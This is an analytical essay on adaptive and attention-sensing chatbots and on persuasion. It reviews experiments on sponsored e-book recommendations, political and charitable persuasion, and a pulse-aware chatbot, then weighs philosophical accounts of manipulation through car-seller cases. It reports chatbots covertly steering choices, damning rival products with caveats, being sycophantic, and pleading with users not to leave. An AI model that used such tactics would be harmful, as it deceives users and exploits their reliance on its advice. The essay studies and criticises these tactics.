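Holding attention is easier to justify in teaching, because a pupil whose mind has wandered is not learning. Researchers worked on this long before current language models. *AttentiveLearn* (2026) lists several early systems, including Szafir and Mutlu's ARTFul, which used EEG to monitor attention during a lecture and then suggested which parts to review. Others used eye-tracking to detect mind-wandering during recorded lectures or to adapt a tutor's behaviour to the pupil's gaze.

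*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes a newer AI assistant that helps people while they read. It uses gaze data to detect hesitation, rereading and long pauses on a passage, and guesses from these what the reader finds difficult. Participants reported that it often picked out the exact terms or sentences they had struggled with. They appeared to express confusion less often and had to direct the conversation less than people whose assistant had no gaze data. Some learning results improved, but there was no clear gain on tests of definitions or of wider understanding of the concepts. The researchers conclude that the main benefit is directing help to where the reader needs it.

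NeuroChat and Aura did not clearly improve learning either. Aura's users did need less time, which is a benefit but would count as a failure under an engagement objective.

So responding to attention does not reliably make people learn more. But the developers of these tutors can also measure success by test results, so they know something is wrong if pupils look fascinated and then fail. Companion chatbots have no such test, and unless their makers ask users how they are doing, engagement may be the only result the makers see.

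### When longer use is good evidence

Engagement is a fair measure of benefit when people can easily stop, have their own purpose and stay longer because the chatbot serves that purpose better. A car buyer who asks about child seats, then boot space, then insurance is probably getting something from each answer. Even then, conversation length is better for telling a useful answer from a useless one than for ranking two useful ones, since the better one may settle the matter sooner.

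Time spent is a poor measure of whether a chatbot serves its user when people stay because the chatbot is harder to leave, rather than because its answers are better. The clearest example is time spent after the user has said goodbye. It is also a poor measure for people who use a chatbot in place of company, because they can enjoy the conversation and still be worse off in other ways, such as eating dinner alone. First impressions mislead too. A company that tested the warm and cold versions in a single conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth in engagement ratings almost threefold.

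A company could find out whether holding users' attention serves them. It could count messages sent after a goodbye separately from those sent before it, ask users a week later whether they were glad they had spent the time, or randomly invite some of them to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments of this last kind, in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy and some were happier.

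Without such checks, the loss is easy to miss. Suppose the buyer types that he has to collect his children, and the chatbot replies that he should hear one thing about the engine before he goes. He stays another minute and a half and arrives late at the school, but the company's records show a longer conversation and no complaint.

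## How far can an adaptive chatbot steer what people choose?

The best evidence on selling comes from the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots told to promote certain titles changed the choice of about one person in three. The chatbots wrote their recommendations after reading what each customer had typed, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much that tailoring contributed. Other experiments have tested parts of the question separately, mostly with political opinions and donations.

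### Choosing an e-book

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. The software displayed titles and secretly marked a random fifth of them as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models and showed five books at a time. The neutral chatbot put the sponsored title first but displayed the catalogue's own descriptions. The persuasive chatbot wrote its own descriptions and was instructed to promote the sponsored title. In a labelled version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In a concealed version, the chatbot had to persuade without arousing suspicion.

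| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
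| Persuasive, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The detection score is the average share of sponsored books among those a participant named as favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the sponsored share, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it by 34 points over the neutral chatbot. The instruction worked for all five models, and sponsored shares ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, these differences could be due to chance.

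The label lowered the share by 5.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the labelled and concealed groups two weeks after the others, which makes comparisons between the two waves slightly less reliable. The low detection score in the labelled group may understate how many people noticed the promotion, because participants were asked whether they had noticed "bias", and someone who had seen the labels might not have called open promotion by that name.

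Concealment reduced the chatbot's success by about a third, but participants still chose sponsored options much more often than those who used the neutral chatbot. Fewer than one participant in six noticed anything.

### What the dollar shows

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

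But in every group, more than 60% preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Most participants therefore cared little about the book they had picked, whether or not a chatbot had steered them. A choice like that is easier to redirect than the choice of a car.

The researchers then told participants which titles had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the group with the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had first kept their book now gave it up for the dollar, or about one in six. Five people switched from the dollar to the book. The one-in-six figure may understate the regret among people who had been steered, because the group also included people who had chosen an unsponsored book.

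Participants had also agreed not to look the books up online, so they lacked a defence that ordinary shoppers have. A car buyer, for example, can read reviews, take a test drive and ask a friend. On the other hand, Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored titles at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote whichever product suited the customer best and might persuade more people.

### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

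To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three language models label the sales techniques used in the descriptions from the three persuasive versions. They counted a technique only when all three models agreed. The models' labels closely matched those of two human coders on a test sample.

The unlabelled persuasive chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives and hardly ever did so for the others. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to link a book to the customer's stated tastes if the book was sponsored. It rarely made outright false claims. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer, while rival books got caveats or a flat sentence.

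Presenting rival books unfavourably predicted people's choices better than praising sponsored ones did. Customers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to every rival and to no sponsored title than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for links to the customer's tastes. These are correlations, because each model chose its own techniques in response to the conversation. A customer already warming to a sponsored book might have prompted the chatbot to say more in the book's favour. Praise may also matter more than the analysis suggests, since the chatbots used it so consistently that there was little variation to study.

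In the car pitch, this technique would sound like balanced advice. The chatbot might spend a paragraph on how the sponsor's car suits a family of four, then call a rival "a decent option, though some drivers find it cramped".

According to the paper's appendix, the concealed chatbot was told to keep its descriptions similar in length. This gave it less scope to neglect the rivals, which helps to explain why it persuaded fewer people. Both unlabelled persuasive chatbots were also told that users had consented to being deceived. That was true in the experiment, and saying so may have made the models more willing to comply, but a dishonest seller could make the same claim falsely.

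The appendix also confirms that no group saw a fixed sales text that gave every customer the same praise for the sponsored book and the same caveats about its rivals. Such a text might have produced most of the 61%, or much less.

### Conversation against a fixed message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared how far conversation and a written message shift political opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more).

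If the other differences between the two formats also favoured conversation, that gain is an upper estimate of what adaptation contributed. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for a chatbot to supply far more material than fits in 200 words, and material seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Several techniques built around the listener, such as appealing to the person's own moral values, moved opinions less than simply telling the models to be persuasive.

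A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with people, including world champion debaters. The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, but much of its advantage depended on how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

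The slowed-down AI could still respond to everything the other person wrote, and conversations had almost as many turns as before. The 4.2-point drop in persuasion therefore came from the reduced amount and speed of text rather than less adaptation. Adaptation may well explain some of the remaining 10 or so points, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of hearing a dozen claims.

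*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between single messages and interactive conversations. It compared only eight results of one kind with four of the other, from different studies, so it is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one experiment.

The 2025 experiments also used a reward model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, to predict which reply would change the user's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and the reward model picked one, much as Chai's did to get more replies from users. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Even the larger gain may not come from a better fit to the listener, because the chosen replies also contained more claims.

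These results suggest that a car seller's chatbot would be persuasive without a sensor if it were well informed and had a lot to say. They also suggest a risk for the buyer, because in the 2025 experiments, instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims rated accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### What it helps to know about the listener

A chatbot can also adapt to information it has before the conversation starts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In some versions, they also used details such as age, gender and party to train the chatbot or the reward model. Averaged over all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point.

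An earlier debate experiment seems to contradict this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant. People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. GPT-4 without the information also did better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant.

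The 81.7% figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 had without any personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared personalised AI with the same kind of AI lacking the information, which isolates the effect of personalisation. The fact that one result was significant and the other wasn't doesn't show that personalisation made a large difference in the debates, because two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold, especially in a small experiment.

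The debate result also looks larger because it is reported as a change in odds. If 30 in 100 people move towards a human opponent, odds that are 81.7% higher mean that about 44 in 100 move towards GPT-4. That is a considerable increase, but not 81.7% more people. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the average shift on a 100-point scale, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

A plausible reason for the small gain in 2025 is that people reveal what matters to them in conversation, and a chatbot can respond to that without having a file on them. If a customer types that he needs room for three child seats, also knowing his age adds little.

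Other studies of personalisation give mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which messages tailored by GPT-3 did only modestly better than a well-written generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested written appeals for donations, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

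That last result matters for a system that relies on attention signals. With the 70% sensor described earlier, most "interested" readings were wrong when few topics interested the listener. If a pitch about car engines puts off a buyer who cares about safety, a system with a bad sensor could lose sales that a standard pitch would have made.

### Likeable, convincing or effective

A chatbot might also adapt its manner instead of its arguments. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots that asked 360 people to give to charity. Each combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive style, and emotional or rational reasoning. These personalities changed how people felt and what they thought of the chatbot, but had no overall effect on their donation decisions. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and found them less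 competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them.

Each chatbot kept the same personality throughout, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if a chatbot changed its manner to suit the listener. But it does show that such a system could go wrong by judging its success from the listener's reactions. For example, if it dropped the pessimistic tone because people seemed unhappy, donations might fall.

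Voice conversations show a similar gap between how people feel and whether they change their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two versions, the model had instructions to hold one of these positions but not to persuade anyone, and in a third it had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model. The study had 616 participants.

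On an 11-point scale, opinions moved almost a full point towards "not far enough" when the model took that side, and 0.4 points towards "too far" when it took the other. Even the model with no assigned position moved people almost 0.4 points towards "not far enough". A company can therefore influence its users without making that its chatbot's goal.

The model was sycophantic in at least 87% of conversations in every version, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers checked against their own. Sycophancy was associated with users enjoying the conversation, feeling that the model agreed with them and finding it persuasive, but not with any change of opinion. Since the researchers didn't vary sycophancy and nearly every conversation contained it, they could easily have missed an effect. The experiment also had no text version, so it can't show whether speaking makes a chatbot more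 persuasive.

If a car seller asks customers how convincing the chatbot was, their answers could reflect how pleasant it was, so sales figures would be a better guide to its influence on what they buy.

### From opinions to money

Results about opinions may not carry over to sales. An argument that makes someone think better of electric cars might not make them buy one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points and also encouraged donations, but the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on behaviour.

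In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. The fundraisers had to work by text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

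The effects mostly faded. In the political experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again, typically after ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading matters less to a seller than to a political campaign, because a customer who buys a car still owns it after the enthusiasm has gone.

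### A chatbot that received the listener's pulse

Only one of these experiments gave a persuasive chatbot live signals from the listener's body. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen from a list. In half of the conversations, the model received a summary of the signals after each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

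In the first two conversations, when participants did not know that the chatbot sometimes had the signals, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with them and 2.33 without. Over all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with signals and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 1.07.

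These differences are large, but they don't show that reading the body's signals helped, because Wei and colleagues switched on the instruction to adapt and the signals at the same time. The instruction might have improved the chatbot even if the signal data had been meaningless. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw emotional adaptation when the model had only the instruction or only the data, and almost always saw it when the model had both. So the model used the data, but it could have responded just as visibly to false data.

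Another possible explanation is how often the chatbot asked questions. In the logs, 68% of its replies contained a question with the signals switched on, compared with 92% without them. People may have found statements more convincing than repeated questions. If so, a developer could get the same effect by telling the chatbot to ask fewer questions.

Participants learned about the sensing before their third conversation. The advantage in rated persuasiveness then shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, while the advantage in opinion change did not change significantly. Because everyone learned this at the same point, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the sensing from the effects of tiredness or practice.

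Heart rate and pupil size are also poor measures of attention, and nobody in the experiment bought anything, so there is no good estimate of how many more cars Rosenberg's imaginary couple would sell if the glasses could detect when the listener was paying attention.

### The experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment needs a comparison that keeps everything the same except whether the signal belongs to the listener. Every participant would wear the same eye-tracker and receive the same explanation that a chatbot might use its data. They would get £20 to spend on one of several products or to keep, and the researchers would pick the sponsored product at random. They would then assign each person to one of four groups:

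- The fixed group reads a sales pitch that is the same for everyone.
- The text group talks to a chatbot that responds only to what they type.
- The live-signal group talks to the same chatbot, which also receives their own attention readings.
- The borrowed-signal group talks to the same chatbot with readings recorded at the same point in a different person's conversation.

The chatbots in the last two groups would have the same instructions to adapt, and neither would be told whether its readings were live or borrowed. If the chatbot with the live signal sold more than the one with the borrowed signal, the gain would come from measuring the listener it was talking to. If both outsold the text version by the same amount, the cause would be the instruction to adapt or a change in style, as it may have been in the headset experiment. Comparing the text group with the fixed group would show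 what ordinary conversation adds, provided that the fixed pitch contained as many claims as the conversation and took as long to read.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If about half of the participants buy the sponsored product, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 3.92 / d²

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires about 390 people per group, close to the 400 that Salvi and colleagues used for their e-books. Detecting a difference of five points requires about 1,570, and two points about 9,800. The small gains from personalisation in the political experiments suggest that the true difference could be at the lower end of this range. Webcams would make it possible to recruit that many people online, but they measure gaze less accurately, so a null result might only mean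 that the sensor was too crude.

The researchers should also check whether the live readings predicted what people bought. They should let participants return the product a week later, because a technique that increases both sales and returns has persuaded people to buy things they did not want.

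## When does responding to a user become exploiting them?

An experiment can measure how many cars an adaptive chatbot sells and how many buyers return them. Whether the chatbot treated those buyers fairly is a moral question. Even a satisfied customer does not settle it, because a seller can trick someone into buying a car that suits him. Philosophers disagree about where acceptable influence ends, and five cases bring out their differences:

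- A tutor notices a pupil's attention drifting and changes the example.
- A car seller stops talking about the sound system because it bores the buyer.
- A car seller stops mentioning the car's mediocre crash ratings, although the buyer came for a safe car.
- A car seller notices that the buyer worries about looking poor and keeps returning to that worry.
- A companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

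In each case, the speaker is a chatbot. The sellers have labels saying who pays for them, but the couple in the coffeehouse are disguised, which raises a separate problem.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work later. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay, or argues that shoppers stay out late in summer, so longer hours would bring more commission. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them. Whether she persuades or coerces them, her staff understand what she is doing. But if she has no power to sack anyone, the threat misleads them about their options, and she is manipulating them.

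An influence counts as hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it violates assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers don't need to know the psychology behind graphic warnings on cigarette packets, because they can guess that health officials want them to quit. If they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to push smokers towards drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated. By the same standard, a car buyer doesn't need to know how a chatbot weighs his replies, as long as he can assume it is trying to sell him a car. The coffeehouse couple violate a different assumption, that the people at the next table are ordinary customers.

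Hidden influence need not involve anything false or harmful. In another example, a woman loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends secretly arrange to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, although the articles are true and she made the choice she thought best. They would not call it manipulation if her friends had openly paraded martinis in front of her until she gave in, because she would have known what her friends were doing.

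An open guilt trip is the hardest case for this account. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, cites an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, yet many people would say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are either coercion, if the victim can't resist, or persuasion by bad reasons, if she can. Neither description fits very well when guilt wears someone down over a weekend.

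Klenk adds that, on this view, a sales trick isn't manipulation if the buyer sees through it, even though the seller does the same thing either way. Susser and colleagues can soften this result because they also describe manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Their definition remains influential in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they don't know about.

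### Influence that leads people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating another person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from it. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

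People can manipulate others without lying. A charity's collectors may not mention how much of the money goes on salaries. An advertiser may suggest that a car will make its owner young and attractive without claiming so. Suppose Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays. If Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that anxiety makes her give in, he is manipulating her. A car seller does something similar by leaving out crash ratings, or by getting a buyer to give too much weight to a worry about looking poor.

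On this account, no technique is manipulative in itself. Someone isn't manipulating a listener by vividly describing starving children so that the listener gives their suffering its due weight. The account fits adaptive chatbots, because a chatbot could use the same sensor and the same change of subject to direct a buyer's attention towards what matters to him or away from it.

In Noggle's definition of manipulation, the ideal that counts is the influencer's own view of what the other person should believe, want or feel. Noggle wanted manipulation to resemble lying, which depends on what the liar believes. The philosopher Gillian Brock answered with the case of a sincere advertiser. Suppose a seller honestly thinks that a man with a cheap car ought to feel ashamed, and spends an hour trying to make a buyer feel that way. By Noggle's definition, this is not manipulation, just as someone who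 sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. Noggle accepts this and says that such conduct may still be wrong for other reasons. With a chatbot, it is unclear whose sincerity, if anyone's, could decide whether the user is being manipulated.

Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to explain as manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), because the victim may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In Noggle's later, broader theory, which he discusses in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), manipulation is influence that works by causing a mistake, such as giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. A user who thinks she should go to bed but stays because a chatbot keeps pleading makes that mistake.

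### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In his definition, someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing so.

A method fails the test for exploitation if its designers would have chosen it even if it showed users no reasons to act. A meditation app passes if its designers send a reminder because it shows users why they might want to meditate. It fails if they send it to raise engagement, even if users learn something from it. A car seller who tells a buyer to imagine what the buyer's own colleagues would think also fails, whether or not the buyer sees through the tactic.

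Klenk's account fits machine learning closely. A bandit algorithm returns to a topic because it held attention, but its formula doesn't include the reason it did. A reward model that predicts replies doesn't include people's reasons for replying either. A company that trains a chatbot only to get replies therefore influences people carelessly, even when the answers happen to help them.

One objection is that the definition covers too much. It would count much everyday selling as manipulation, as well as parents getting small children to do things without showing them the reasons, as they often do. Klenk accepts this because he does not regard manipulation as bad by definition. So showing that a chatbot manipulates people is not enough to show that it wrongs them.

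The definition also covers too little, because it concerns only reasons in favour of what the influencer wants. A seller might carefully explain three real strengths of a car but leave out its crash ratings. He is not careless about the reasons for buying it, but he has still failed a customer who wanted a safe car.

### Taking unfair advantage

Exploitation raises a different issue, that of who gains from a person's weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that benefiting from someone's vulnerability is not always wrong, since nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a hole in an opponent's defence. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) also denies that exploitation is wrong by definition. It traces our usual disapproval to the belief that taking advantage of a vulnerability is shameful for the exploiter and degrading for the victim.

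Exploitation and manipulation can each occur without the other. A garage that charges a stranded driver five times the normal price exploits him even if it displays the price openly. The friends who posted articles about alcohol manipulated the woman without exploiting her, because they were not trying to profit from her weakness.

It is hard to say when an advantage is unfair. Suppose a buyer tells a chatbot that his old car has just broken down and he needs another by Monday. A seller could use this information to offer quick delivery, which benefits the seller by meeting the buyer's need, or to raise the price because the buyer can't wait, which uses the need against him.

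The two wrongs often occur together online. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. In their longer article, they treat only covertness as strictly necessary. They also discuss a 2017 newspaper report that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could tell when teenagers as young as 14 felt stressed, anxious or useless. They consider aiming advertisements at such moments unquestionably manipulative. Facebook denied offering this kind of targeting.

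### Four marks for software

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. Susser and colleagues require that someone intends the influence to be hidden, and Noggle requires an intention to lead the other person astray. Software may have neither intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whatever increases purchases. It could settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

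In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues propose judging AI systems by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing what they do or want helps it reach its objective. A recommender system, for example, may keep users engaged more easily if it makes their behaviour more predictable. Systems that can easily influence people will often have this incentive, because their rewards depend on how people act.

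According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense does not require a humanlike mind. This definition distinguishes a chatbot that upsets a customer by chance from one that systematically upsets customers because that serves its objective.

The accounts differ on the honest dealer whose chatbot learns that worrying buyers about their brakes gets more replies. He did not intend to hide anything or mislead anyone, so Susser and colleagues and Noggle would probably not call it manipulation. Klenk would, because the dealer chose a training method without caring whether it showed buyers real reasons. The chatbot clearly has an incentive, and the regular pattern is some evidence of intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can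 manipulate by wanting someone to do something and being reckless about the means. The dealer may meet that standard if he never checked what his chatbot had learnt to say.

### The five cases compared

The table applies each account to the five cases, assuming that the company behind the chatbot knows what it does and approves.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Exploitation | Marks present (Carroll and colleagues) |
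|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor changes the example | No | No | No, if the new example serves to explain | No | Incentive, intent |
| Seller drops the sound system | No | No | Yes, if only attention matters | No | Incentive, intent |
| Seller drops the crash ratings | Yes, if the buyer can't tell | Yes | Not necessarily | Arguably, of his reliance on the seller | All four |
| Seller plays on insecurity | Only if the buyer doesn't notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incentive, intent, harm, often covertness |
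| Companion pleads | The plea is open, but its purpose may not be | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses loneliness or guilt for gain | Incentive, intent, harm, perhaps covertness |

The tutor can be acceptable under every account, and Klenk's is the only one under which the seller who drops the sound system might be unacceptable. All five cases involve incentive and intent, because each chatbot adapts to pursue a goal. The cases therefore differ mainly in covertness and harm.

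Leaving out the crash ratings is serious because the buyer said he wanted safety. Customers know that sellers rarely volunteer a car's weak points, but having told the seller what he wanted, this buyer may take silence to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

The accounts disagree most about the companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay. The user can see that it is asking her to stay, but she may not know that its maker benefits from longer conversations, or that the chatbot may have no need for her. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) say they think developers should consider how a chatbot treats the user, as well as whether its words are true and harmless. One of their examples of emotional pressure is a chatbot that asks, "Why are you ignoring me?" They also cite research showing that people apply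 social expectations to machines even when they know that no one is there. A plea can therefore work on a user who is not fooled, as the polite replies in the farewell experiments suggest.

### Why the undisclosed car pitch is wrong

None of the labelled sellers deceives the buyer about who is talking. The couple in the coffeehouse do, and the case against them rests on four premises:

1. The company wants the man to take the couple for ordinary customers. It could object that nobody told him so and that he jumped to a conclusion. But the software makes the couple look real and waits until he glances away before it adds them. Noggle counts deliberately creating a false impression as manipulation, even when the speaker asserts nothing.

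2. The company expects his mistake to make the couple's praise more convincing. A sceptic could reply that nobody has tested the pitch and that the man may care only about the facts. In that case, the company could label the couple and lose nothing. If it keeps the disguise because it expects an advantage, it is trying to influence him through a false belief, and the attempt needs defending whether or not it succeeds.

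3. Influencing someone's purchase through a deliberately created false belief is wrong unless something justifies it. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher who published a book on the subject in 2025, denies that manipulation is inherently bad and calls it a "lubricant" of social life. People do soothe each other's insecurities without announcing it, and an interrogator might manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The premise leaves room for both, because most people welcome tact and saving lives is a strong justification. It requires only that the company have some justification too.

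4. The company has none. It might say that the car suits the man, or that he accepted advertising in return for cheaper glasses. But the couple could have recommended the same car with a label floating above them. And someone who agrees to see advertisements has not thereby agreed to sit among people who don't exist. If he had knowingly signed up for disguised characters, as a theatre audience does for actors, this premise would fail.

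The pitch is therefore wrong even if he loses no money. This conclusion also doesn't depend on the pitch depriving him of his autonomy, his ability to govern his own choices, which is open to dispute. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy in practice.

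The argument doesn't depend on the feedback loop either, since the couple would also wrong the man if they recited a fixed script. Susser and colleagues think manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets a person's particular weaknesses, so adaptation can make matters worse. But the disguise is enough to make the pitch wrong, and it is much harder to decide whether the pitch would be wrong without it.

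### Good salespeople do the same

A good car seller watches her customer's face. She stops talking about the sound system when he looks bored and says more about the engine when he leans forward. She wears a smart suit, laughs at his jokes and doesn't begin with the car's weak points. She earns commission if he buys. Most people would say she is doing her job well. If a chatbot labelled as one does the same, it is hard to see how it wrongs the customer, and anyone who calls it manipulative seems bound to say the same of her.

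Ordinary manners strengthen this objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, dressing up for an interview tells an employer little about what someone is like every day, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Adaptation also spares the buyer a fixed speech about loudspeakers. And critics can overestimate commercial influence, as Michael Phillips argued about advertising in 1997 after reviewing a large body of evidence. The e-book experiment suggests that chatbots can influence people more than he might have expected, but its participants cared little about the books.

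The objection works against Rosenberg's broad use of the word "manipulation". A system does not manipulate someone merely by sensing their interest and adjusting its pitch, even if a sponsor pays for it. The AI seller that drops the sound system from its pitch is doing what a decent human seller would do.

It does not excuse the other two sellers. A human who concealed crash ratings from a customer who wanted safety, or played on his shame about money, would also be acting badly, even though many people do the same. Every seller has to put some topics before others, but that is no excuse either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a similar excuse to a man on a crowded underground train who pushes a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Some bumping is unavoidable on a crowded train, but he pushed his rival deliberately.

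The comparison with salespeople also depends on what the customer expects. A customer in a showroom knows that he is hearing one side. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, breaks the terms of the relationship between two people. The terms between a salesperson and a customer allow a one-sided pitch. But a companion chatbot presents itself as a friend, and few people would accept a friend who tried to keep them talking because someone else profited from it.

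Rosenberg could still reply that the comparison is unfair because machines are too powerful. Even if a human could make each of the same moves, the customer might be much less able to resist them when an AI makes them.

### Seven advantages over a human seller

Rosenberg lists seven "asymmetries" between an AI agent and the person it talks to. He bases his case for most of them on what the technology can do rather than on measured effects on buyers. Only the information asymmetry has strong experimental support and is also difficult for a human seller to match.

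**Information.** An AI agent can produce facts faster than a listener can check them. In the debates run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write at roughly human length and speed. A car seller also knows more about cars than the customer does, but can't write 300 words in an instant, so the customer has more time to think.

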